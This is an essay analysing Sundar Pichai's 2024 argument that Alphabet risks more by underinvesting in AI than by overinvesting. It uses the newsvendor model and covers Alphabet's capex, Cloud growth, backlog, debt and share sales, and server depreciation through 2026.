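# Sundar Pichai's argument that underinvesting in AI is riskier than overinvesting

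## What Pichai said in July 2024 and how the argument works

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, argued on a quarterly call with Wall Street analysts on 23 July 2024 that spending too little on artificial intelligence was a far bigger risk for the company than spending too much. Alphabet was then spending about $13 billion a quarter on servers, data centres and other long-lived assets. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), so it now has much more spending to justify.

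Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising. In the second quarter of 2024, ads on Search, YouTube and other websites brought in $64.6 billion of its $84.7 billion in revenue (Alphabet, 2024). Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells software to businesses, brought in $10.3 billion. Younger ventures such as the robotaxi company Waymo, which Alphabet groups as Other Bets, brought in less than $0.4 billion.

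Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets. A company spreads the cost of each asset over its useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it, and deducts part of the cost from profit each year. That yearly charge is depreciation. Alphabet's capex for the quarter was $13.2 billion, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier, while its depreciation was only $3.7 billion, so most of the cost of the new equipment had yet to be deducted from profit. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capex, reflects the spending immediately. Alphabet's was $13.45 billion, which is $26.64 billion of operating cash flow minus $13.19 billion of capex.

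Ruth Porat, the finance chief at the time, told analysts on the call that nearly all of the capital spending went to technical infrastructure, with servers the largest item and data centres next. She expected spending to be roughly $12 billion or more in each quarter of the year. Axios (2024) reported that this put the year's total above $49 billion, 84% more than Alphabet had averaged over the previous five years.

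Alphabet could afford the spending, since it held $101 billion in cash and marketable securities against $13.2 billion of long-term debt. In that quarter it paid shareholders about $18 billion in buybacks and dividends, more than it spent on capex. Its quarterly filing, Alphabet (2024), also listed a backlog of $78.8 billion, mostly at Google Cloud. Alphabet expected to earn about half of this backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned, within two years.

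### The exchange with Ross Sandler

Pichai made the remark in answer to a question from Ross Sandler, an analyst at the bank Barclays. Sandler thought the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, had too little compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models) to meet demand in mid-2023, which companies usually call being supply-constrained. He thought they were roughly meeting demand by mid-2024 and might be "overbuilt next year if these CapEx growth rates keep up". He asked whether Pichai thought this was fair, and also asked about the return on invested capital, which is yearly operating profit after tax divided by the money invested to earn it.

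Pichai answered neither part directly. According to the official transcript, Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), he began by calling AI "a very transformative area" and said it made sense to invest aggressively and early in something that cuts across all of the company's businesses. He then said, in the line that reporters picked up, that in a transition like this one "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", ending the sentence with "for us here". If Alphabet had overinvested, he said, the infrastructure was "widely useful for us", had a long useful life, and could be used for other work. He said that failing "to be at the front" had "much more significant downsides". He finished by telling Sandler that the company obsessed over every dollar.

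Press versions of the quote differ. The Financial Times, in a report that the NZ Herald reprinted, has "dramatically higher", and SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet beats the Street but slowing ad growth drags on stock price* (2024) has "significantly greater". Both omit "for us here", which Axios kept. This omission matters more than the change of adverb, because it makes Pichai seem to be making a claim about the whole industry. The fuller wording limits the claim to Alphabet, which has its own AI chip (the TPU), its own cloud business and several products with billions of users. Pichai could therefore have been right about Alphabet even if Sandler was right that the hyperscalers as a group were about to build too much. A start-up that buys servers with borrowed money and has one product to run on them could not make the same argument.

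Pichai had particular reasons to worry about being late. The Financial Times reported that critics had accused him of moving too slowly to make money from large language models, a technology that Google researchers conceived and that OpenAI, with Microsoft's backing, made popular. That experience may have taught him the consequences of underinvesting, or led him to overestimate them. Alphabet's shares closed 5% lower the day after it reported its results, but those results also showed slowing advertising growth, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors viewed its capital spending.

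### What the argument rests on

Pichai gave no figure for either risk. His answer breaks down into five premises:

1. AI is a defining technology, and a company that wants a place in it has to invest early.
2. One investment serves Search, YouTube, Cloud and the Other Bets.
3. Surplus infrastructure lasts for years, and Alphabet can find other work for it.
4. Falling behind the front costs more than carrying a surplus.
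5. Alphabet watches its spending closely.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about falling behind, which nearly restates the conclusion. Sharing one investment across many businesses gives that claim some support, because a shortage of compute would hurt several of them at once, while a surplus in one could go to another. But the surplus can be reused only if their needs don't drop together. If demand for AI is lower than Alphabet expected, Search, YouTube and Cloud could all have spare servers in the same year.

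Whether the claim about reuse holds depends on what the money bought. The largest expense Porat listed was servers, which age much faster than buildings, and observers disagree about how much value surplus servers keep.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous, since it can mean how likely a bad outcome is or how bad it would be. Pichai went on to talk about "downsides", so he probably meant how bad it would be. If so, he could think overbuilding quite likely and still want to spend. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how excess capacity could set off market corrections and financial stress, and how too little capacity could leave AI firms with worse and less reliable services. It doesn't rank these dangers, and it concludes that the data are too thin to tell which is coming. Pichai's ranking is a further judgement that needs its own support.

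### The newsvendor model

Operations researchers have a standard model for decisions of this kind. Pichai did not mention it, so applying it to his answer is an interpretation, but it helps show how much his premises would justify.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* sets it out with a street seller who must decide each morning how many newspapers to buy, before knowing how many people will want one. Each paper too few loses the seller the profit on a sale. That is the cost of shortage. Each paper too many loses the purchase price, less whatever the seller can get for it as scrap, and that is the cost of excess. One more paper is worth buying as long as the chance of selling it, times the cost of shortage, is at least the chance of being stuck with it, times the cost of excess. The seller should therefore stop at the quantity that demand stays at or below with probability

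cost of shortage ÷ (cost of shortage + cost of excess).

In one of the MIT examples, a gift shop buys a dated Christmas ornament for $55, sells it for $80 and clears leftovers in January for $40. Each ornament it is short costs it $25 in lost profit and each one left over costs it $15, which gives a ratio of 0.625. The shop expects to sell between five and eight ornaments, with an average of 6.6. Given the probabilities in the example, its best order is seven, even though it will have unsold stock 45% of the time.

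Suppose each missing unit of compute costs a company 4 and each unneeded unit costs it 1. These numbers are invented, since Pichai gave none. The ratio is 4 ÷ 5, so the company should build to the 80th percentile of demand and expect a surplus in 80% of cases.

Later overbuilding would therefore not by itself show that Pichai was wrong, because a company that followed the rule perfectly would have idle capacity four times out of five. Van Mieghem (2003) reaches a similar result in *Capacity Management, Investment, and Hedging*, a review of research on capacity decisions. When firms buy several kinds of capacity at once, the best plan includes "safety capacity", and typically some of it sits unused however demand turns out. This makes Pichai's argument harder to test, since idle servers alone will not settle it. A critic would need evidence about the costs of overinvesting and underinvesting.

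The model gives less comfort to anyone who wants to use the argument for spending without limit. Suppose that expected demand is 100 units and that actual demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25. The best capacity then rises with the cost of shortage, but slowly:

| Cost of shortage, as a multiple of the cost of excess | Percentile of demand to build to | Best capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
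| 1 | 50th | 100 |
| 2 | 67th | 111 |
| 4 | 80th | 121 |
| 9 | 90th | 132 |
| 100 | 99th | 158 |

Even when a shortage costs a hundred times as much as a surplus, the company should build only 58% more than it expects to need. Building more than the target is expensive too. If a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus, building 121 units leads to an average loss of 35 from shortage and excess together. Building 160 raises that loss to 60, which is worse than the loss of about 50 if the company ignores the asymmetry and builds 100.

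So "dramatically greater" indicates a direction but not an amount. The amount also depends on how uncertain demand is. Doubling the standard deviation of demand raises the best capacity at four to one from 121 to 142. Van Mieghem describes marketing managers who want enough capacity to cover every possible sale because they reason that a customer lost once is lost forever. The plan that maximizes expected profit is a compromise between that plan and one that keeps every machine busy.

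*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) grants that the big cloud companies' capex is partly defensive, because holding back could lose them customers, but points out that defensive capex still destroys value if it earns a low return on invested capital. Under the paper's simplified test, a year's AI revenue should cover that year's capex divided by its useful life, plus running costs and the cost of the capital tied up. Pichai gave Sandler no figures for such a calculation. He had said earlier only that AI products for cloud customers had brought in "billions" so far that year, while capex for the whole company was $25.2 billion in the first half. Part of the return may be advertising revenue that Alphabet would otherwise have lost, which makes his case plausible, but company accounts don't record avoided losses, so it is very hard to check.

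The newsvendor model leaves out two things that matter for Alphabet. The seller orders only once, whereas Alphabet orders every quarter and can adjust as it learns more. The model also omits the difficulty of getting the money back after a change of mind. Van Mieghem lists both flexible timing and this difficulty among the usual features of investment. Together they are a reason to build less now and wait for news about demand, unless waiting is itself harmful, as Pichai in effect said it is in his remark about the front.

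The model's other omission is that it assigns the same cost to every surplus unit. A growing company can absorb a small surplus within months, but a very large one would be outdated before anyone needed it. The cost per surplus unit therefore probably rises with spending, and an asymmetry that held at $13 billion a quarter may be weaker at $51 billion. Alphabet would also find it harder to pay for a mistake now. Gerut put its free cash flow for the third quarter of 2026 at minus $9.1 billion.

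### How much is the front worth?

An answer Pichai gave earlier on the same call is in some tension with the need to be at the front. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley had asked where generative AI was catching on faster or slower than expected. Pichai replied that business customers now had a lot of models, and that these were "all kind of converging towards a sort of base capabilities". He said the next wave of work was in building solutions on top of them.

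If that was right, owning a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) was worth less than it sounds, because rivals would soon have something similar, and a company that came second would lose little. In the example above, if the cost of shortage falls from four times the cost of excess to twice, the best capacity drops from 121 units to 111.

The best reply is that the value lies in the products built on the models, and Pichai himself argued much of this. When Sandler asked whether model improvement was about to stall, he answered that putting models to real use mattered more. He had already told analysts that all six Google products with more than 2 billion monthly users ran on Gemini, the company's family of AI models. Serving that many people takes a lot of compute whether or not Gemini is better than its rivals, and a shortage would make Search slower or worse. The models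 may also have been converging only among companies that kept spending, in which case a company that stopped would fall behind.

I think is not available to a company's accounts, but the reply does change what being at the front means.

(Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above, beginning "I think", is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section's last paragraph follows.)

This reply changes what being at the front means. It supports buying servers to run models for users and cloud customers, but it gives less support to training ever larger models in order to lead, which also takes compute. It also makes the return depend on products, and Pichai was cautious about those in July 2024. He saw traction among business customers in some areas, such as coding and customer service, with hard work still to do. On the consumer side, he told Nowak that monetization was "something we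 will have to earn on top of it".

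## Alphabet's case for spending more, 2024 to 2026

Alphabet's quarterly capex almost quadrupled in the two years after Pichai answered Sandler, and its executives changed their reasons for spending. In 2024 Pichai warned about missing a transition. By 2026 he and his colleagues mostly said that customers wanted more compute than Alphabet could supply, a claim outsiders can at least partly check.

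### Spending and plans

Capex came to $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025, as Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*, reported. Alphabet then raised its plan for 2026 twice:

| Period | Capex | Plan for 2026, given with that period's results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | none yet |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | $175–185 billion (February) |
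| First quarter of 2026 | $35.7 billion | $180–190 billion (April) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $44.9 billion | $195–205 billion (July) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion (October) |

Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so it would have to spend $63 billion in the fourth, 23% more than in the third, to reach even the bottom of the range. At the midpoint, it would spend 2.2 times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

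The figure for 2027 is less firm. In October, Ruth Porat, now Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, said only that capex would "increase significantly". Later that month, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* that the company planned to spend more than $300 billion. Gerut also gave a figure of $300 billion, but added that Anat Ashkenazi, who succeeded Porat as finance chief, had put off further details until the fourth quarter.

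More capex does not always mean proportionately more capacity. In February, on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi warned that equipment supply, component prices and the timing of payments could all change reported capex. If component prices rise, part of any increase in spending buys no extra capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent about $3.7 billion less than the $55.1 billion analysts had forecast, according to Wheatley, even though it had been telling investors all year that it was short of compute. Either late deliveries or late payments could explain the shortfall.

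### From a missed transition to unmet demand

The argument began to change in 2025. That July, on its *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025), Alphabet raised its spending plan for the year to $85 billion, mainly because of demand from cloud customers. In February 2026, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs noted that much of the last couple of calls had been about the gap between demand for AI and capacity, and he asked how Alphabet would close it. Pichai agreed that the company had "been supply-constrained, even as we've been ramping up our capacity". He said that how much of the gap it could close in 2026 depended on what it had done in earlier years, and that he expected the shortage to last all year.

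Later on the same call, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked the executives what kept them up at night. Pichai said compute capacity, and listed power, land and supply chains as the constraints. He wanted to meet "this extraordinary demand" and to get the company's investments "right for the long-term". The last phrase could include a worry about overbuilding, but every constraint he named limited how much the company could build.

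Shmulik had also asked Ashkenazi whether Alphabet aimed for a particular level of operating profit or free cash flow. She replied that Alphabet looks at what its own teams and its customers need, estimates what each investment might yield in the near and long term, sets a total for the company and then divides it up. It also considers its cash flow and balance sheet. This is roughly how a company would weigh the cost of shortage against the cost of excess. But Ashkenazi gave no minimum return and none of the estimates, so investors can't check how good the procedure is.

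By July 2026, Pichai was presenting the shortage as good news. In his prepared remarks for the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, he called being supply-constrained "a sign of momentum and rapid adoption" (Pichai, 2026).

The newer argument is better than the old one in one important way, because Alphabet can observe a shortage, whereas it could only predict the harm from falling behind. Sandler had suggested in 2024 that the big cloud companies might be overbuilt by 2025. Alphabet says it was not. Its executives have an interest in saying so, but the Cloud results below would be hard to produce with many idle servers.

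However, if the time lag Pichai described meant that capacity in 2026 depended on earlier spending, a shortage in 2026 suggests that Alphabet spent too little in 2024 and 2025. It is much weaker evidence about whether $200 billion is the right amount for 2026, since much of that money will buy capacity for 2027 and later.

The meaning of "supply-constrained" also depends on whose demand is unmet. Ashkenazi said the money was for frontier models at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, as well as for Google's consumer and advertising products, Cloud customers and the Other Bets. A bank that asks for more servers than Google Cloud has is offering to pay for them. DeepMind's demand for servers for a training run is also real, but Alphabet itself estimates what that demand is worth. The term covers both cases, and a company that expects a lot from its next model can be short of compute however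 much it builds.

### Porat's timing argument

In an interview at a Fortune conference on 12 October 2026, Porat restated the case for building early. Her interviewer brought up a report by Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies, who thought the AI boom would most likely end in "massive capital destruction" in the United States as cheaper Chinese open-source models took market share. Porat replied that Alphabet was "capacity constrained", that demand for compute was growing, and that a company has to invest for the long term because "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

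Pichai's 2024 answer implied that waiting to learn more about demand was harmful, and Porat's gives a practical reason. If power, land and chips take years to secure, a company that waits will be short of capacity until more arrives.

But long lead times also make forecasts less accurate. In the newsvendor example, doubling the uncertainty about demand raises the best capacity and doubles the average loss, from 35 to 70, even for a company that builds that capacity. Porat's point therefore supports building earlier, and perhaps building more, but the long lead times make an expensive mistake more likely.

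The "too late" argument is also stronger for land and power than for this year's chips. Ashkenazi said in February that about 60% of spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and the other 40% to data centres and networking equipment. Buildings and power connections probably have to come first. Alphabet could secure those early and delay some of its server orders until it knew more, although Pichai did say that time horizons in the supply chain were getting longer.

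Porat's answer on returns is less convincing. She told Fortune it was "illogical" to say that a company could face demand beyond its capacity and yet be unable to earn a return. But demand depends on price, and a company that rents out compute for less than its full cost can have a queue of customers and still lose money. The return also depends on what customers will pay over the equipment's useful life, and Wood was predicting that cheaper rivals would take those customers away later. The best evidence on whether Alphabet is in this position comes from Google Cloud.

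### Google Cloud's results

| Quarter | Cloud revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Operating profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $17.7 billion | 48% | $5.3 billion | 30% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $24.8 billion | 82% | $8.8 billion | 35% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | 36% |

Cloud's operating profit was $3.6 billion a year before the last of these quarters, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Profit therefore tripled over that year, while revenue doubled.

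These are the strongest figures in Alphabet's case, because customers have already received the service and the profit is calculated after depreciation on the equipment in use. If Cloud were filling its data centres by selling compute below cost, its profit margin should have fallen, but it rose. For now, that is a fair answer to the worry about the queue of unprofitable customers. Much of the equipment Alphabet bought in 2026 has yet to add to depreciation, however, and Cloud's revenue will have to keep growing quickly to cover the added expense.

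The jump to 103% also includes sales of complete TPU systems that customers install in their own data centres. Google Cloud previously offered TPUs only by renting them out in its own. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Kurian said that growth without them was still "very, very strong" and that the main cloud platform brought in the vast majority of revenue, but he gave no figures for either claim.

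A TPU system in a customer's building earns money for Alphabet and shows that people want its chips, but it doesn't show that Alphabet's capital spending on its own data centres is earning a good return. A customer who buys a system may also not buy another the next quarter, whereas a customer who rents keeps paying. The 82% growth in the second quarter may be a better guide to the underlying trend, if TPU sales were smaller then.

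### What the backlog adds

Google Cloud's backlog rose by 55% in the last quarter of 2025, to $240 billion, and Pichai put it at $514 billion in July 2026. At Cloud's revenue rate on each date, the backlog grew from a little over three years' worth of sales to more than five, because customers have been signing contracts much faster than Alphabet can fulfil them.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports a still larger figure, $567.7 billion, from Alphabet's third-quarter filing. This figure covers all of Alphabet, so its difference from July's number doesn't reliably measure Cloud's growth. It also includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, so not all of it comes from customers independent of Google.

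A contract is better evidence of demand than a forecast, because the customer has promised to pay. But Alphabet can earn the money only by supplying the compute, so the backlog also commits it to building capacity. Some of the 2026 spending is therefore less risky than it looks, since it already has a buyer. Alphabet took on the risk earlier, when it agreed to the price and the quantity. If it underestimated the cost of supplying the compute, a larger backlog would mean a larger loss.

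Alphabet has some evidence that the contracts understate demand. In February Pichai said that existing customers were using over 30% more than they had committed to, and by July the figure was over 50%. But the largest commitments are recent. Alphabet signed more deals worth over $1 billion in 2025 than in the previous three years combined. Use beyond a modest contract from 2023 or 2024 is weak evidence that other customers will use all of a very large one from 2026.

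### Search

Alphabet's claim that AI spending pays off is much harder to test for Search than for Cloud, and Search brings in about twice as much revenue.

Search revenue grew by 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, then by 19%, 17% and 12% in the first three quarters of 2026. Analysts had expected 15% for the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut. Alphabet's executives credit AI with much of the growth, and their explanations are plausible. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said in February that Gemini models helped match ads to long, complicated searches that had been hard to make money from. Pichai said people used Search more once they had tried AI Overviews, the written answers above the results, or AI Mode, where they can hold a conversation.

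Usage growth and revenue growth seem to have diverged in the third quarter of 2026. Pichai said AI investments were driving search queries, which were growing at their fastest rate in five years, Xinhua reported. But Rijo found in the filing that paid clicks grew by only 8%, compared with 11% for the first nine months of the year, while the average price of a click rose by 4% in both periods. Paid clicks also include clicks on ads in Gmail, Maps and Google Play, so the comparison with search queries is rough. Still, Alphabet seems to have been answering many more queries without a matching rise in ad clicks, and each AI answer uses compute.

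That could be temporary. In February Schindler described ads in AI Mode as an early experiment, and companies often add advertising to a new product after it has gained users. It could also mean that AI answers give people less reason to click on anything.

Alphabet's growth figures don't show how much AI contributed, even in the quarter when growth reached 19%. Schindler singled out strong advertising from retailers as a source of growth in late 2025, and Pichai said that Search usage hit a record during the 2026 World Cup. Without AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google might have kept most of its growth, or it might have lost users to chatbots, in which case 12% growth is a good result. Because of this uncertainty, neither the earlier acceleration nor the later slowdown is strong evidence for or against Alphabet's case.

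### What would spending less have cost?

A rough calculation favours Alphabet's decision to spend more in 2025. Keeping capex at the 2024 level would have saved $39 billion. Cloud's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $7.5 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $30 billion higher annualized. If a third of that increase depended on the additional equipment, keeping capex flat would have cost Alphabet about $10 billion a year in Cloud profit, before any harm to Search or Gemini. The one-third share is a guess, but the decision still looks fairly good at a fifth, provided that the profit lasts for several years.

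That reasoning doesn't carry over to 2026. The midpoint of Alphabet's planned range would raise its yearly capex by about $109 billion, nearly three times the previous year's increase. To do as well, Alphabet needs a correspondingly larger increase in profit, from customers who will mostly use the equipment in 2027 and later.

Alphabet could also ease the shortage more cheaply by getting more out of the servers it had. Pichai said in February that the cost of serving Gemini, per unit of use, had fallen by 78% during 2025. At the lower cost, the same money pays for about four and a half times as much use. Rising demand took up much of the gain. Customers' direct use of Google's models rose from 7 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to about 22 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A company whose costs fall this quickly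 might reasonably buy more servers, because each becomes more useful, but it should also worry about how many it will need if usage growth slows.

How much a shortage costs Alphabet depends heavily on what customers do when it can't serve them. If they go to Amazon or Microsoft for good, Alphabet loses all the profit it would have made from them. If they sign a contract and wait, the profit only arrives late. At a discount rate of 10%, a one-year delay costs about one-eleventh as much as losing the profit entirely. The backlog grew during the shortage, which suggests that customers accounting for much of the demand have been willing to wait. That supports Alphabet's revenue forecasts but weakens the argument that being short is so dangerous. This evidence is one-sided, though, because the backlog doesn't include customers who went elsewhere.

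Alphabet has been short of compute for two years, so it has some evidence about what a shortage costs but almost none about a surplus. It has not yet had to find other work for a large surplus of AI servers, or write them off, so it has had no opportunity to test Pichai's claim that underinvesting is the greater risk.

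## The case that Alphabet and its rivals are overbuilding

Sceptics expect Alphabet to end up with the surplus capacity it has so far avoided, and they think this would hurt it much more now than in 2024. Alphabet has begun to pay for AI with borrowed money and new shares, and it spends much of the money on servers, which age quickly. A large part of the revenue it is counting on seems to depend on one AI lab, and cheaper models could reduce what AI labs can charge.

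### Cash, debt and new shares

In mid-2024 Alphabet paid for its servers out of its own cash and had plenty left over for shareholders. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent more than it brought in, with free cash flow of minus $5.9 billion. That was its first negative quarter since Google went public in 2004, according to Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet*. Free cash flow fell further in the third quarter, to minus $9.1 billion.

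Alphabet's long-term debt was $13.2 billion in mid-2024. Alphabet's second-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists the face value of that debt as $49.1 billion at the end of 2025 and $101.1 billion in June 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company sold another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter.

It also stopped buying back shares and began selling them. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), from a law firm that represented the company, gives a total of $90 billion for June 2026, but this includes $40 billion of shares that Alphabet had permission to sell later:

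| Part of the offering | Size | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary shares for the public | $20.7 billion | About $355 (Class A) or $352 (Class C) each |
| Ordinary shares for Berkshire Hathaway | $10 billion | About 1% cheaper |
| Preferred shares | $19.3 billion | 6.25% yearly dividend; convert into ordinary shares in May 2029 |
| Programme for selling shares gradually | Up to $40 billion | None sold by the end of June |

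Alphabet received $49.6 billion from stock sales in June, after costs. It sold another $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter, probably through a programme of gradual sales that it set up mainly to cover taxes on employees' shares.

Interest is not yet a large expense for Alphabet. It sold $20 billion of dollar notes in early 2026 at an average rate of 4.8%, and a year's interest on $100 billion of debt at that rate would equal about 3% of its annual operating income. Spending its own cash also had a cost, because Alphabet could have earned interest on that money or returned it to shareholders.

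The sceptics' point is that each additional unit of spending can cost more to finance than the interest rate suggests. Suppose Alphabet plans to borrow $70 billion in a year at 4.8%, and borrowing another $10 billion would raise the rate on the whole $80 billion by a quarter of a percentage point. The extra $10 billion would then cost $680 million a year instead of $480 million, an effective rate of 6.8%. The quarter point is invented, but lenders usually charge more as a borrower's debt grows.

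Selling shares has a similar problem. *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell to $289.95 in after-hours trading on 28 October. At that price, raising $10 billion takes about 22% more shares than it did in June, so existing shareholders give up more of the company to buy the same servers. If the cost of excess capacity rises by half in the newsvendor example, the best capacity falls from 121 units to 115.

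Alphabet's operations brought in about $180 billion of cash in the year to September 2026. If that grew by 13%, as it did over the first nine months of 2026, capital spending of $300 billion in 2027 would exceed it by nearly $100 billion.

Alphabet's defenders can reply that the business is healthy, since operating income rose 30% in the third quarter, to $40.6 billion. Rijo also calculated that a $21.2 billion swing in working capital, which includes unsold stock, unpaid customer bills and taxes, deepened the quarter's cash deficit. Without the swing, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. Some of this cash should come back. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, probably because it was building TPU systems for customers who will pay for them later. But a hardware business needs more stock as it grows, so not all of the swing is temporary.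 Even $12 billion would have been only half of the previous year's figure.

Alphabet also raised much of the money before it needed it. In the first half of 2026 its operating cash flow still exceeded its capital spending by $4.3 billion, although it also spent $34 billion on acquisitions, mainly the security company Wiz. In June it held about $155 billion in cash and bonds, not counting its shares in SpaceX and other listed companies. In its presentation to investors that month, Alphabet (2026) called the share sale a "proactive move" to keep its finances flexible. Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quoted, thought investors were punishing Alphabet for using shareholders' money, but he called this a "'how do we pay for it' problem" and did not doubt the demand.

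All this makes it very unlikely that a surplus would ruin Alphabet, but a surplus could still be expensive, and Pichai's argument was about the cost.

### How long the servers last

Pichai said in 2024 that surplus infrastructure had a long useful life. That is true of buildings, which Alphabet depreciates over up to 40 years. But about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers, and Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 list their useful life as about six years.

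Six years may be too long an assumed life for this equipment. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by stretching the assumed lives of their equipment while buying chips with a product cycle of two to three years. The companies disagreed about how long servers last. At the start of 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

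How long Alphabet assumes its servers will last matters a lot for profit. If it buys $10 billion of servers and spreads the cost over six years, it deducts $1.67 billion a year. Spread over three years, the deduction is $3.33 billion a year. Alphabet spends the same cash either way, but a server that lasts three years has to earn twice as much a year to pay for itself as one that lasts six. If Alphabet assumes six years and the servers turn out to be worthless after three, it has to write off the remaining $5 billion.

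If 60% of a $200 billion budget goes on servers, the yearly charge for the servers Alphabet buys in 2026 is $20 billion if they last six years, or $40 billion if they last three. The extra $20 billion is about an eighth of Alphabet's yearly operating income. Alphabet could afford that for one year's purchases, though it would be painful. It would be considerably worse if Alphabet had overestimated how long its servers last for several years in a row.

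Alphabet has yet to record most of these depreciation charges. It starts depreciating an asset only when the asset is ready for use, and in June it had $122.8 billion of equipment and buildings that were not yet ready, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. Depreciation rose by 49% in the third quarter, while capex rose by 114%. The 30% growth in operating income is therefore higher than it would be if all the equipment were already in service.

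Google can answer Burry from experience. Amin Vahdat, who runs its AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use. This is good evidence that the chips keep working, but weaker evidence about their value in a surplus, because a company short of compute will keep almost any working chip busy. If newer chips were plentiful, the old ones might not be worth the electricity needed to run them.

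The resale or rental value of surplus servers also depends on how much spare capacity other companies have. Alphabet could rent its surplus to customers of Amazon or Microsoft if it alone had overestimated demand, but if the whole industry had, its rivals would also have spare servers and rents would fall. Search and YouTube could still use some of Alphabet's surplus, but only as much as they needed.

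Alphabet could even end up with more capacity in a slump. It has promised to cover certain payments on data centres that other companies are building if those companies default. Its maximum exposure under these promises rose from $16.9 billion to $43.8 billion in the first half of 2026. After a default, Alphabet may take over the lease, which would be much less useful in a glut than in a shortage. In the same filing, Alphabet warned investors that if its partners failed or the industry ran into trouble, it might "have excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". Companies list many unlikely dangers in their filings, so the warning is weak evidence of the odds, but it clearly qualifies what Pichai told Sandler.

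Alphabet has much less freedom to change its plans each quarter than its capex figures suggest. By June it had $811 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, about four times its planned capex for 2026. These are mostly for technical infrastructure and inventory, though some of the hardware will go to customers who buy TPU systems. The long-term supply agreements generally run through 2030. The best reply to the overbuilding argument is that Alphabet is growing quickly and could work off a surplus by ordering less the following year, but how far it could do so is uncertain.

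### Who is behind the backlog

In May 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had committed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years. That was more than 40% of the backlog Alphabet had just disclosed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026), which relayed the story. The $200 billion figure came from one unnamed person, and neither company gave a dollar amount when announcing the deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* adds that the deal starts in 2027 and covers five gigawatts of server capacity.

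If the figure is right, the backlog is weaker evidence of broad demand than it seemed. The backlog grew by about $222 billion in the first quarter of 2026, from $240 billion to $462 billion. Anthropic's commitment could account for nine-tenths of that growth, if Alphabet counted all of it in that quarter. Alphabet also began including contracts of a year or less in the backlog that quarter. The backlog grew by another $52 billion in the second quarter, so one deal probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

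The rest of the industry has a similar problem. Contracts tied to Anthropic and OpenAI make up over half of the cloud providers' $2 trillion backlog, according to Devdiscourse's *Anthropic's $200 Billion Cloud Deal with Google*, which draws on The Information. If the two labs grow more slowly than they expect, several cloud companies could have spare servers at once.

Alphabet is also financing Anthropic, its customer. It agreed to invest $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic meets certain targets, BTW Media reported. Some of that money will presumably return to Alphabet as cloud revenue. But even if all $40 billion did, it would cover only a fifth of Anthropic's $200 billion commitment, and the rest would have to come from Anthropic's own customers or other investors.

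A bigger concern is that if Anthropic ran into trouble, Alphabet would have to write down its stake and might also lose its largest known cloud contract. Alphabet's profit for the second quarter of 2026 included $99 billion of pre-tax investment gains, mostly from Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Fortune (2026).

However, Alphabet leaves cancellable contracts out of the backlog, so Anthropic can't simply cancel. Alphabet also expects to earn just over half of the backlog within two years, so outsiders will soon see whether customers are paying. But an insolvent customer can't pay even if its contract is binding, and most of Anthropic's spending would come after 2027. Alphabet has to build much of the capacity before it knows whether Anthropic can pay.

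### Cheaper models

Chris Wood's forecast of capital destruction depends on cheaper Chinese open-source models taking market share. Anyone can download and run such a model, so many companies can offer the same one and compete on price. American labs would then have to charge less for their own models or lose customers, and either way they would have less money for compute.

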